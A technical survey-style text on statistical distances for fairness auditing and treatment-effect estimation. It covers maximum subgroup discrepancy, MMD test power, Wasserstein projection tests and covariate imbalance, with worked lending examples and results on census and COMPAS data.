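Pairs of groups are few compared with combinations of attributes. An auditor who wants to check Black women, disabled veterans over 60 and every other combination faces a number of subgroups that multiplies with each attribute. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues designed the maximum subgroup discrepancy (MSD), the measure in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, for this problem. For two sets of people, such as those a model accepts and those it rejects, it is

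$$\text{MSD}(P,Q)=\max_S\big|P(S)-Q(S)\big| .$$

Here $S$ is any subgroup defined by the values of one or more protected attributes. MSD is an integral probability metric whose test functions are 1 inside a subgroup and 0 outside it. TV allows every event, including combinations such as "Black women or white men", so MSD cannot exceed TV.

Suppose the people a lender accepts are half Black women and half white men, and the people it rejects are half white women and half Black men. Women make up 50% of both sets, and so do Black people, so checking one attribute at a time shows no difference. TV is 1, and MSD is 0.5 because Black women are half of those accepted and none of those rejected.

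The main result is a limit on sampling error. If there are $k$ yes-or-no attributes and the smaller sample has $N$ people, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\text{MSD}\;\le\;\widehat{\text{MSD}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2k+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The proof uses the fact that there are at most $3^k$ subgroups, because a subgroup's definition can require a yes, require a no, or ignore each of the $k$ attributes. The chance that a sample's estimate of one subgroup's share is off by a given amount falls exponentially with $N$. Adding up these chances over all the subgroups gives a bound up to $3^k$ times as large. To offset that factor, the sample only needs to grow in proportion to the logarithm of $3^k$, which is about $1.1k$.

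With 10 yes-or-no attributes there are 59,049 subgroups, and a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 78,000 people in each sample. With 20 attributes there are 3.5 billion subgroups, but the requirement only rises to about 142,000. These figures are conservative. With the exact count of subgroups and the standard inequality for a single share, the same argument gives about 12,300 people per sample for 10 attributes. An attribute with several values counts as several yes-or-no attributes, so race with nine categories counts as nine.

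The drawback of this low requirement is that MSD compares a subgroup's share of one whole group with its share of the other. Suppose a lender accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a subgroup that makes up 1% of them. That subgroup is 0% of those accepted and 2% of those rejected, so it contributes only 0.02. If the lender accepts 55% of men and 45% of women in equal numbers, women contribute 0.10. MSD therefore reports the milder disparity, because it affects more people. An auditor who is worried about small subgroups should also compare acceptance rates within them, though the margins of error will be wide.

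### The solver and the census experiments

Even with enough data, checking billions of subgroups one by one would take too long. Němeček and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. One unknown per attribute value shows whether the subgroup's definition includes that value, and one per person shows whether that person belongs to the subgroup. Constraints keep the definition and the membership consistent, and the solver looks for the definition with the largest gap in shares. It skips subgroups with fewer than ten people in the data. Unlike an ordinary rule-learning program, the method can prove that no other subgroup has a larger gap.

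They tested it on ten datasets from the 2018 US census. In five, they compared Californians who had a particular outcome, such as earning more than $50,000 a year, with those who didn't, using only protected attributes. In each of the other five, they compared the populations of two states. The datasets had 13,837 to 378,817 people and about 1,200 to 5.8 billion subgroups. The dataset for Hawaii and Maine had over 400,000 times as many subgroups as people.

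In one experiment, researchers drew samples of five sizes from each dataset, ranging from 1,000 people to everyone, and repeated this five times. They checked how quickly each distance approached its value on the full data. The TV and Wasserstein estimates were still changing at the largest sizes. In many cases the TV estimate fell by 0.3 between the smallest and largest samples, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true value may be lower still. Maximum subgroup discrepancy (MSD) settled quickly, and MMD did about as well. The MSD solver found the subgroup with the largest gap within ten minutes in all but 13 runs, and it always found a gap at least as large as the two rule-learning programs did.

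MMD's good result is due in large part to the kernel, which scores two people by the share of attributes on which they agree. With this kernel, the squared MMD is the sum of squared differences between the two groups' shares at each value of an attribute, averaged over the attributes. Because it compares attributes one at a time and ignores combinations, it is exactly zero for the lender that accepts only Black women and white men. The experiment shows that MMD settles quickly on this data, but an auditor looking for overlapping disadvantage would need a different kernel.

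Němeček and colleagues report another comparison in favour of MSD. MSD was about 0.7 for Hawaii and Maine and 0.3 for Mississippi and New Hampshire, while the Wasserstein distances and MMD were between 0.15 and 0.2 for both pairs. MSD does separate the two pairs, but a single attribute may be enough to explain these figures. White residents are roughly a quarter of Hawaii's population and more than 90% of Maine's, which alone gives a gap of about 0.7.

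*Sample Complexity of Bias Detection with Subsampled Point-to-Subspace Distances* (Martinez Matilla and Marecek, 2025) tests whether a single subgroup's histogram stays within a tolerance of the population's in every bin. With many features there are too many bins to check, so the test checks a random selection. Any violation it finds is real, but it can miss violations. When only one bin in a thousand violated the tolerance, it missed the violation more than half the time. Sampling bins saves computing time but doesn't reduce the error from having few people in the data. The Python toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) includes both this test and MSD.

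### Does MMD need exponentially many people?

The case for MSD rests partly on a table of how many observations each distance needs. In the table, this number grows exponentially with the number of features for TV, MMD and W2. That is right for TV and W2 in general, but the bound above for MMD doesn't depend on the number of features. By that bound, about 35,000 people per group are enough to estimate the squared MMD to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

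The table cites *Minimax Estimation of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Radial Kernels* (Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Schölkopf, 2016) for MMD, but the paper's abstract suggests the opposite. The paper derives lower bounds on the error of any estimation method, and these match the existing upper bounds up to constants that depend only on the kernel. The usual estimate of MMD is therefore about as good as any estimate can be, and its error shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/2}$.

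The confusion may come from an intermediate step. The NIPS review of the paper mentions two lower bounds, a first for Gaussian kernels that depends on the dimension of the data and a second that doesn't. Neither could make the requirement exponential, because a lower bound can't exceed an upper bound that holds for every distribution. Martinez Matilla and Marecek more carefully call the situation for MMD "more complicated". The table is also wrong about W1. It lists an infinite number of observations, citing a paper on whether computers can solve optimisation problems, but Dudley's rate implies a finite number that is exponential in the number of features.

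So the claim is wrong about estimating MMD to a fixed accuracy. But a fixed accuracy isn't always enough, because the true MMD can be extremely small. Suppose two groups follow bell curves in every feature and differ by one standard deviation in a single feature. With a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth stays at one standard deviation, the squared MMD is about 0.001 with 10 features and 0.000005 with 20. An estimate that is right to within 0.1 is too rough to distinguish these values from zero.

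### Accurate estimates and weak tests

Ramdas and colleagues argue that many people had confused how hard it is to estimate MMD with how hard it is to test whether it is zero. In the simplest textbook case, testing whether an average is zero is easier than estimating it. For MMD with many features, testing is harder. The estimate stays accurate, but the test loses power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

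The table uses their formula for the same two bell-curve groups, this time with the bandwidth set by the median rule. The third column is the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate when the groups are identical and have 100 people each.

| Features | True squared MMD | Chance variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.0060 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.0026 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.0030 | 0.00085 | 3.5 |
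| 1,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00027 | 1.1 |

Adding features shrinks both the chance variation in the estimate and the true value, but the true value shrinks faster. With 1,000 features, a test with 100 people per group will miss the difference more often than not, although a test on the one relevant feature alone would find it easily.

Ramdas and colleagues confirmed in simulations that power fell as they added features, at every bandwidth they tested. They also explain why earlier experiments had suggested otherwise. In one, the groups differed by the same amount in every feature, so each new feature added evidence and made the problem easier. They propose a fairer comparison that adds features while holding constant the total information separating the groups, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

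*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a similar failure in a related test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With many dimensions, the test cannot detect dependence that is only nonlinear and leaves each pair of components uncorrelated.

A non-significant MMD on a table with hundreds of columns is weak evidence that two groups are alike. Extra columns make the test stronger if the groups differ a little in most columns, but if they differ in only one or two, every irrelevant column makes it weaker. As with TV, it helps to test only the scores or the columns the model uses.

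### Data that arrive as a stream

Very large groups can also cause difficulty, because a platform that scores millions of people a day in several data centres may not want to store or share every score. Basu and Chanda (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Wasserstein and TV Distances*, estimate the Wasserstein and total variation distances from a short summary of the data. "Sublinear" means that the memory needed grows more slowly than the number of people.

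One method sorts each score into a narrow bucket as it arrives and keeps a limited number of counters. If the bucket already has a counter, the program adds one to it. Otherwise, it gives the bucket a free counter. If none is free, the program subtracts the median count from all the counters, which frees those of the rarest buckets. Common scores keep nearly correct counts, and most of the lost information is in the thin tails. Several data centres can each keep a summary and merge them later.

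With data on $n$ people, the error for W1 is on the order of $n^{-1/2}$ and memory use grows like $\sqrt n$. For TV, the error is on the order of $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes 8 times the data, and memory use grows like $n^{1/3}$. Both results ignore logarithmic factors and assume that extreme values are rare. The W1 result also assumes a density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere, and the TV result assumes one that changes smoothly. The method handles only one number per person, so it suits scores but not whole sets of features.

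Basu and Chanda tested the W1 version on US census income data that arrived from ten sources and covered 416,625 people, about half men and half women. They trained one model to predict income and another to predict whether it exceeds $40,000, then measured W1 between each model's outputs for men and for women. The relative error fell below 0.1 with 12,500 buckets for the income model (3% of the number of people) and 750 for the yes-or-no model (0.2%).

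They measured that error against the exact distance between the same data in buckets, so it shows the accuracy lost by saving memory and doesn't include sampling error. The memory saving is also smaller for some audits than it looks. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an auditor can count them in 1,000 bins of width 0.001 and get W1 to within 0.001 of its value on the full data, using 1,000 counters per group however many people there are. The method is more useful for predictions without a fixed range, such as incomes or loan amounts, because the right bins aren't known in advance.

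## Measuring imbalance between treatment groups

Auditors also use these distances to check claims about the effect of a treatment, such as a loan, a medicine or a training programme. These claims are usually based on comparing people who received the treatment with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Covariates are the features recorded before the treatment, and covariate imbalance is a difference between the two groups' distributions of them.

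Suppose the lender in the running example offers coaching on managing debt. Without coaching, a borrower's chance of repaying is their income in thousands divided by 100. Coaching raises that chance by 5 percentage points for everyone. If the coached borrowers have group A's incomes and the others have group B's, 65% of the coached borrowers repay and 40% of the others do. Attributing the whole 25-point gap to coaching would overstate its effect fivefold. The other 20 points come from the difference in income, and they equal the Lipschitz bound of 0.01 × 20 = 0.20.

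An auditor comparing demographic groups may report the distance itself. When the groups are coached and uncoached borrowers, a distance between them is a sign that the estimated benefit of coaching may be wrong. The lender can prevent this problem by assigning the coaching at random, which is impossible with sex or race.

Randomising makes the expected difference in group averages zero, but a single draw can still leave the groups unbalanced. Suppose four borrowers earn 20, 20, 80 and 80 thousand, and two of them are randomly chosen for coaching. Over the six possible draws, the difference in average income between the coached pair and the other pair averages zero. But two of the six draws put both high earners in the same pair, which makes W1 60 thousand, so W1 averages 20 thousand. Like other sampling error, this imbalance shrinks as the trial grows.

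### Errors in estimated individual effects

Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*, published in 2017, proved a limit on how wrong such estimates can be for individuals. A person's estimated effect is the difference between two predictions, their outcome with the treatment and their outcome without it. Only one of the two ever happens, so the data can't show how good the other prediction was. The limit is

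$$\text{error in effects}\;\le\;2\,\big(e_0+e_1+B\,D-2\sigma^2\big).$$

The error in effects is the average squared difference between estimated and true effects. $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the average squared prediction errors among untreated and treated people, and $\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the random variation in outcomes, which no model can predict. $D$ is an integral probability metric between the two groups, such as W1 or MMD. $B$ measures how quickly the model's expected error can change between similar people. For W1, $B$ is a Lipschitz constant.

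The square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the two squares, so the squared error in the estimated effect is at most twice the sum of the squared errors in the two predicted outcomes. The model of treated outcomes is trained only on treated people but is also used to predict outcomes for untreated people. Its average error can differ between the two groups by at most $B\times D$, by the same argument as the Lipschitz bound, applied to the model's errors instead of its scores.

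Suppose a model predicts the probability that a borrower would repay if coached. Its predictions are off by 20 percentage points for people who earn 20 thousand, by 10 points for those who earn 40 thousand, and are correct for everyone else. Its average squared error is 0.006 among the coached borrowers, few of whom are poor, and 0.019 among the uncoached. The squared error changes by at most 0.0015 per thousand of income, and the W1 distance between the two groups' incomes is 20 thousand, so the average error among the uncoached can be at most 0.006 + 0.03 = 0.036. If the lender had assigned coaching at random in a large population, the two groups would have nearly the same incomes and nearly the same average error.

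Shalit and colleagues used the limit to design a training method called counterfactual regression. A neural network converts each person's features into new ones, called a representation. One branch of the network then predicts the outcome with treatment, and another predicts it without. Each person's data train only the branch that matches whether they were treated. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to W1 or MMD between the representations of treated and untreated people. The network could reduce this distance just by shrinking all the values in the representation, so they fix the representation's scale.

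They tested the method on two datasets, IHDP and Jobs. IHDP covers 747 premature infants, of whom 139 received home visits from specialists. The features are real, but a formula generates the outcomes, so the true effects are known. The dataset's creator made the treatment groups imbalanced by removing a biased subset of the treated children. Jobs combines a randomised trial of job training with 2,490 untrained people from a separate survey. Policy risk is the average loss from giving job training to everyone the model predicts will benefit and nobody else. The figures below are for people outside the model's training data, and lower is better.

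| Method | IHDP, individual effects | IHDP, average effect | Jobs, policy risk | Jobs, average effect on trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear regressions | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian regression trees | 2.3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Two-branch network, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| With MMD penalty | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| With Wasserstein penalty | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

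Most of the improvement on IHDP came from the network. The Wasserstein penalty cut the remaining error in individual effects by a fifth but hardly changed the error in the average effect. On Jobs, neither penalty changed the policy risk. Shalit and colleagues suggest this is because they could check results only on the randomised part of the data, where there is no imbalance to correct. The MMD in these experiments used a linear kernel, which compares only the groups' average representations.

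Later researchers found the IHDP benchmark less reliable than it looked. *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2021) reports that errors varied by orders of magnitude between simulated versions of the data because the outcome formula contains an exponential. A few extreme versions therefore dominate the average, and *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) adds that averaging favours methods that happen to do well on them. In a comparison on 100 versions, *Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects via Sufficient Representation Learning* (2024) lists an error of 1.30 for the network without a penalty and 1.16 with one. The error is 11% lower with the penalty, but the standard error of each figure is nearly as large as the difference between them.

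### Balance that discards information

The penalty can also make an estimate worse. If the lender's network ignored income, the coached and uncoached borrowers would have identical representations, and every distance between them would be zero. The estimated benefit of coaching would go back to 25 points. The theorem rules this out by requiring a representation that never maps two different people to the same point, but ordinary neural networks don't have to meet this condition.

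Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, studied when the penalty helps. To predict well, the network spreads out the regions where outcomes vary a lot. To reduce the distance between the groups, it squeezes together the regions where nearly everyone is treated or nearly everyone is untreated. The two aims are compatible only if outcomes and treatment effects vary little in those squeezed regions. Of the four kinds of data they used, they thought this assumption was safe only for IHDP, which is also the benchmark on which the penalty first did well.

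Melnychuk and colleagues recommend omitting the penalty. Their method learns a representation, then corrects the predictions with a separate estimate of each person's chance of treatment, computed from the original features. With most versions of the correction, the method outperformed the two-branch network in roughly two thirds of runs on 77 simulated datasets.

Developers use the same kind of penalty to build fair representations, as Feng and colleagues do. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026) warns that a balanced representation may still contain information about who received treatment. This can happen when the balance is approximate or when a penalty such as linear MMD matches only averages, but not when the balance is exact, because TV is then zero.

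### Bias in a linear regression

Many evaluations use a plain linear regression of the outcome on the treatment and some covariates. Choi (2025), in *On the role of the design phase in a linear regression*, gives an exact formula for its bias as an estimate of the average effect on treated people:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_x\big(f(x)-\ell(x)\big)\big(p(x)-q(x)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the true average outcome of untreated people with covariates $x$, and $\ell(x)$ is the regression's prediction for them. The shares of treated and untreated people with those covariates are $p(x)$ and $q(x)$. The bias is zero if the regression is correct for untreated people ($\ell = f$) or the groups are balanced ($p = q$). Otherwise, it is at most the Lipschitz constant of the regression's error, $f-\ell$, times the W1 distance between the groups' covariate distributions.

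Choi's worked example has one covariate, a yes-or-no trait. A programme raises the outcome by 1 for people without the trait and by 2 for people with it, and the trait itself adds 1. If 80% of treated people and 20% of untreated people have the trait, W1 is 0.6 and the true average effect on treated people is 1.8.

| Regression | Estimate | Bias | Lipschitz constant of misfit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
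| Treatment only | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Treatment and trait | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Adding the trait to the regression halves the bias but doesn't remove it, because the model still assumes the programme helps everyone equally. If half of each group had the trait, both regressions would give the right answer.

A researcher can also reduce the distance by dropping people. Choi simulates 12 treated and 12 untreated people. The treatment has no effect, and the outcome follows a single covariate. W1 between the groups is 0.981, and a regression on treatment alone has a bias of the same size. Keeping only six closely matched pairs lowers W1 to 0.039 and the bias to 0.028. (Choi lists five pairs, but the published figures require a sixth.) Matching discards half the sample, so the estimate describes only the six treated people who remain.

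The same formula works when race replaces treatment. Choi uses Boston mortgage records for 148 Black and 1,336 white men. In a regression with six controls, such as credit history and debt relative to income, Black applicants were 9.9 percentage points more likely to be refused. Choi combines the six controls into one index, the predicted chance of refusal, and W1 between the groups on that index is 0.044. Misfit alone could produce the 9.9 points only if its slope reached 0.099/0.044 = 2.25 somewhere, while the regression line has a slope of 1. After matching, the gap is 11.8 points, W1 is 0.007 and the required slope is about 17. The standard error rises from 1.5 to 4.0 points because the matched sample is smaller.

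This bound does not limit the bias if refusals jump at some value of the index, as they do under a cut-off. For that case, Choi gives a version that uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0.233 before matching and 0.047 after. Another version applies to the balance tables in most published evaluations, which compare only the groups' average covariates. Close averages guarantee a small bias only if the misfit is roughly a weighted sum of the quantities in the table.

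### Dividing trial participants

The organisers of a small trial can reduce chance imbalance before it starts. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *WHOMP*, choose groups that minimise the sum of squared W2 distances between each group and the whole sample. Solving this exactly is NP-hard, but they prove it equivalent to a familiar clustering problem that has good approximations. For a trial with two groups, the method pairs people who are as alike as possible, then randomly assigns one member of each pair to each group. In the four-borrower example, it would pair the two low earners and the two high earners, so both groups would always have the same incomes.

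In a trial with two groups, if outcomes have a Lipschitz constant of $L$ in the covariates, the average squared error of the estimated effect is at most $2L^2$ times the sum of the two squared distances.

Xu and Strohmer simulated samples of 60 people with two features, drawn from three clusters, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average W2 between the groups and the whole sample.

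| Method | 2 groups | 4 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 3.48 | 5.60 | 6.67 |
| Covariate-adaptive assignment | 3.59 | 5.47 | 6.57 |
| Pairing or clustering first | 1.64 | 2.58 | 4.03 |

Covariate-adaptive assignment, which many clinical trials use, balances the number of people with each characteristic across groups. Here it did no better than chance, partly because it has to divide continuous features into bands. These figures compare the methods on the two features that the new method is designed to balance. The gain in a real trial depends on whether those features affect the outcome.

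Choosing at random within pairs also balances unrecorded features on average, which is the main benefit of a lottery. A permutation test on the results should swap labels only within pairs, because the trial could not have produced any other arrangement.

### Treated people without counterparts

When a trial is impossible, the usual remedy is to reweight the untreated group, counting some people more than others so that the group resembles the treated one. To make group B's incomes match group A's, each uncoached borrower who earns 80 thousand gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and each who earns 20 thousand gets 0.25. The weighted repayment rate is 60%, which gives the correct effect of 5 points. The estimate is less precise, however, because it depends heavily on a few high earners. With these weights, 1,000 uncoached borrowers give about as much precision as 450 unweighted ones.

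Reweighting fails if the uncoached borrowers have group C's incomes. Nobody in group C earns 80 thousand, so no weights can make the group represent the 40% of coached borrowers who do. Reweighting can balance A and B but not A and C, even though W1 is smaller for A and C (8 thousand) than for A and B (20 thousand). An auditor should therefore also check for overlap, which means that every kind of treated person has untreated counterparts.

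Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes*, give the example of a treatment received only by people over 30, who are then compared with people under 30. If age affects the outcome, it may be impossible to estimate the treatment's effect at any sample size. They add that overlap between the groups becomes harder to achieve and to check as the number of features grows. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (Xu, Wang and Nguyen, 2026) gives a real example. Leaving aside people who qualify through disability, virtually every American aged 65 or over in a national health survey has Medicare, the public insurance programme. The few who don't are unusual, so they make a poor comparison group.

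The auditor can drop the treated people who have no counterparts. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* describes a matching method that does this automatically, leaving out people on both sides who have no close match. With groups A and C, the auditor would then learn the effect of coaching only for people who earn up to 60 thousand.

Xu and colleagues instead move the untreated people's covariates along a transport map until they match the treated group's, and use a regression to predict the outcomes at the new positions. No one gets a huge weight, so the estimate is more stable. But if the map is exact, the method amounts to averaging the regression's predictions over the treated people, so errors in those predictions carry over to the estimate. For groups A and C, the regression has to extrapolate to predict how uncoached people who earn 80 thousand repay. If it extends the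 straight line from lower incomes, it predicts 80%. If repayment in fact levels off at 60%, the estimated effect of coaching is −3 points when the true effect is 5, and nothing in the uncoached group's data would reveal the mistake.

Xu and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves people only part of the way. The halfway setting moves people who earn 60 thousand to 70 thousand instead of 80 thousand. The regression then extrapolates less, but the groups' average incomes still differ by 4 thousand.

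### Differences nobody recorded

No distance can detect a difference in something that is missing from the data. Suppose coached and uncoached borrowers have identical income distributions, but 60% of the coached borrowers are highly motivated and only 30% of the others are. If motivated people are 20 percentage points more likely to repay, the estimated effect of coaching on repayment is 6 points too high, even though W1, TV and MMD between the two groups' incomes are all zero. Johansson and colleagues stress that observational data alone can't show whether every relevant difference has been recorded.

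An auditor can ask how strong a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) builds this question into the training of models that learn only from untreated people. The method assumes that hidden variables change anyone's odds of treatment by at most a chosen factor, and that the reweighted untreated people stay within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the whole population. Training selects the model that performs best under the worst weights satisfying both conditions. The Wasserstein condition rules out weights that would make the recorded features look implausible, but the limit on the effect of hidden variables is still a matter of judgment.

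### Auditing a model that allocates treatment

These results apply when a model decides who gets coaching, medical care or a training place, and its owner claims that the people it picked did better as a result. The auditor can compute W1 between recipients and non-recipients and multiply it by a plausible slope for the outcome. If the product is at least as large as the claimed benefit, imbalance alone could explain the benefit.

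As with demographic groups, a large distance between treatment groups isn't evidence of unfairness. Recipients of a programme for people on low incomes, for example, should earn less than everyone else.

An advantage of automated allocation over human judgment is that, if the model alone decides and the auditor has all its inputs, no hidden feature influenced the offers, although hidden features may still affect who accepts. But a model with a fixed cut-off removes the overlap between the groups. If the lender's model gives coaching to everyone who earns 40 thousand or less and nobody else, the coached and uncoached borrowers have no income in common. The auditor could ask the model's owner to reverse a random 10% of decisions. Every income level would then contain both coached and uncoached people, with known chances of treatment, but some people who qualify would be refused.

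An owner may also claim that the treatment helps one demographic group more than another, so the auditor should measure imbalance within each group. Suppose W1 between the incomes of coached and uncoached borrowers is 2 thousand among women and 20 thousand among men, and repayment rises by one point per thousand of income. Imbalance can distort the estimate by up to 2 points for women and 20 for men, so coaching may help both groups equally even if it appears to help men 10 points more.

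## Testing a model with the Wasserstein distance

An auditor can also measure the distance between the audit data and a slightly altered version of it. A projection test finds the smallest change to the data that would make the model fair, then checks whether sampling error could explain a change of that size. A worst-case audit finds how unfair the model could become if the population changed by a limited amount.

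### The projection test

Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues (2020), in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness*, proposed the projection test for classifiers. The null hypothesis is that the model meets a chosen fairness condition in the population the sample came from. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all populations in which the model meets that condition. If the condition is statistical parity, $\mathcal F$ contains every population in which the model approves both groups at the same rate. The auditor then computes the distance from the sample $\hat P$ to the nearest member of this set:

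$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal F}\,W(\hat P,Q).$$

The ground metric puts an infinite cost on changing anyone's group or true outcome, so only people's features can change.

Suppose an auditor samples 100 people from each of groups A and B, with incomes that match the running example exactly. As before, we spread each income evenly over a band 20 thousand wide and put the lender's cut-off at 50 thousand. The lender still approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B. The smallest total change in incomes that equalises the rates lowers the incomes of approved people in group A just above the cut-off and raises those of refused people in group B just below it. Changing the incomes of 20% of each group brings both rates to 50%. Those incomes change by 6.7 thousand on average, which is 1.33 thousand per person over the whole sample. For groups A and C the distance is zero, because the lender approves 70%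 of both, although W1 between their incomes is 8 thousand.

The next step is to work out how large this distance would be by chance if the model were fair. Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, show that in large samples, the distance times the number of people $N$ follows a constant times the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom (the distribution of a squared standard normal variable). For statistical parity and two groups of equal size, the constant is $p(1-p)/(2f)$, where $p$ is the overall approval rate and $f$ is the density of people at the cut-off, with both groups counted together.

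In the example, $p$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0.0125 per thousand, so the constant is 10 thousand. A chi-squared variable exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, which puts the threshold at 38 thousand. The test statistic is 200 × 1.33 = 267 thousand, so the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the lender satisfies parity.

### Probabilities and decisions

Taskesen and colleagues tested predicted probabilities instead of decisions. Their condition, probabilistic equal opportunity, requires both groups to have the same average predicted probability among people whose true outcome is good, such as borrowers who repay. They considered only logistic classifiers, whose probabilities change smoothly with the features. The shortest move for each person then follows a line set by the model's weights, so a computer has to search for only one number per person.

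They checked the test on simulated data with a classifier that met the condition, using 2,000 samples of each size. A test at the 5% level should reject such a classifier in 5% of samples. This one rejected it in 0.7% of samples of 100 people, 4.3% of samples of 500 and 4.1% of samples of 1,000. With 100 people the test rejects too rarely, so it will also miss real unfairness more often than it should.

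Si and colleagues instead test yes-or-no decisions. Moving a person helps only if it flips their decision, so the shortest useful move takes them just across the model's decision boundary. To find the smallest total change, the auditor ranks people by how much flipping their decision narrows the gap per unit of distance, then flips decisions in that order until the gap closes. If the model is fair, the number of people who must move grows only like $\sqrt N$, and each moves a distance that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. With probabilities, the smallest change instead moves almost everyone slightly.

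The two versions can disagree about the same kind of model. Many developers use regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. On the COMPAS data about US defendants, Taskesen and colleagues found that a logistic model passed their test once the penalty was strong enough, but became less accurate. Si and colleagues found that even strong penalties hardly reduced their statistic, and the model still failed. Their explanation is that smaller weights pull every probability towards 0.5, which brings the groups' averages together, but anyone who was above 0.5 stays above it. A developer could therefore pass the probabilistic test without changing any decisions.

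Si and colleagues also compared a standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, with one trained by an existing fairness method. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 1,000 times. The table shows how often their test rejected each model at the 5% level. Equal opportunity means equal approval rates among people whose true outcome is good, and equalised odds also requires equal rates among people whose true outcome is bad.

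| Model and condition | Heart rhythm data | COMPAS | Drug use data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, equal opportunity | 68.4% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Fairness-trained, equal opportunity | 11.6% | 16.6% | 21.6% |
| Standard, equalised odds | 75.1% | 100% | 30.5% |
| Fairness-trained, equalised odds | 13.7% | 21.7% | 17.2% |

Fairness training helped on every dataset, but the trained models still failed the test more often than the 5% expected of an exactly fair model. Rejection rates depend on how many people are in the test data, so the standard model isn't necessarily fairer on the drug use data than on COMPAS.

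### Regression models

Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models*, extended the test to models that predict a number. Their main condition is that both groups have the same average prediction. For linear regression, their formula for the squared distance simplifies to

$$\frac{s(1-s)\,\Delta^2}{\lVert\rho\rVert^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the groups' average predictions, $s$ is one group's share of the sample and $\rho$ is the list of the model's weights.

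They tested six models that predict the final grades of Portuguese secondary school students on a scale from 0 to 20. The data cover 649 students, and the models were not given sex or earlier grades. At the 5% level, all six models had a significant gap in Portuguese, but none had one in mathematics. The table shows three of the models, with each gap equal to the girls' average prediction minus the boys'.

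| Model | Mathematics gap | p-value | Portuguese gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.09 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Lasso regression | −0.02 | 0.71 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| Support vector, polynomial | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The lasso model's gap in Portuguese is only 0.07 of a grade point, but its p-value is 0.01. Lasso shrinks a model's weights, so its predictions probably vary little from student to student, and even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance. The test doesn't use the students' actual grades, so it can't show whether the other models' higher predictions for girls were accurate.

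### What the smallest change shows

The projection also gives the auditor the altered data, which Taskesen and colleagues call the most favourable distribution. When the audit looks at decisions, these data show which people are closest to getting a different result, so the auditor can check how the lender handled their cases. The projection also measures how much the data would have to change, in units that people can judge, such as an average of 1.33 thousand a year.

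The smallest change doesn't show what caused the gap. In the running example, it affects only people who earn between about 37 and 63 thousand, although groups A and B differ at every income level. It would affect the same people whether the gap came from low pay in group B or from a badly chosen cut-off.

The features that change can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues fitted a linear model of house prices to 506 areas around Boston and found that its average predictions differed significantly between areas with high and low air pollution. They then found the smallest change that would equalise these averages and ranked the features by how much each contributed. The share of "lower status" residents, as the dataset labels it, contributed most, at about 0.16, followed by distance to employment centres, at 0.016.

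In their formula, however, each feature moves in proportion to its weight in the model, so its contribution is proportional to the square of that weight. A feature with the same distribution in both kinds of area could therefore rank first, and a change of units could change the ranking. To find where a gap comes from, an auditor would do better to compare how each feature contributes to the scores in each group, as Miroshnikov and colleagues do.

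### Treatment assignment with a minimum benefit

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Utility Trade-off via Wasserstein Projection*, test policies that give each person a probability of receiving a treatment. Their null hypothesis is that W1 between the two groups' treatment probabilities is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and that the average benefit, or utility, is at least $r$. The projection finds the smallest change to people's features that would make both conditions true. They derive only an upper limit on how large this change would be by chance, so the test is conservative.

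One simulated pricing problem had younger and older buyers, with click rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each buyer's probability of treatment was their click rate times a factor. The factor for younger buyers ran from 0.55 to 0.9, and the factor for older buyers was 1 minus the younger buyers' factor, so W1 between the groups' probabilities ran from 0.05 to 0.40. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, raising $r$ from 1.2 to 2.8 increased the test statistic considerably. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.05 made the policies look fairer. If the groups' utilities are averaged by group size, the average cannot exceed 1.9 for any population in this simulation, so the higher values of $r$ make sense only as a sum over the two groups.

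Chen and colleagues found that, on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, stronger regularisation made a logistic model more likely to pass the test but less accurate.

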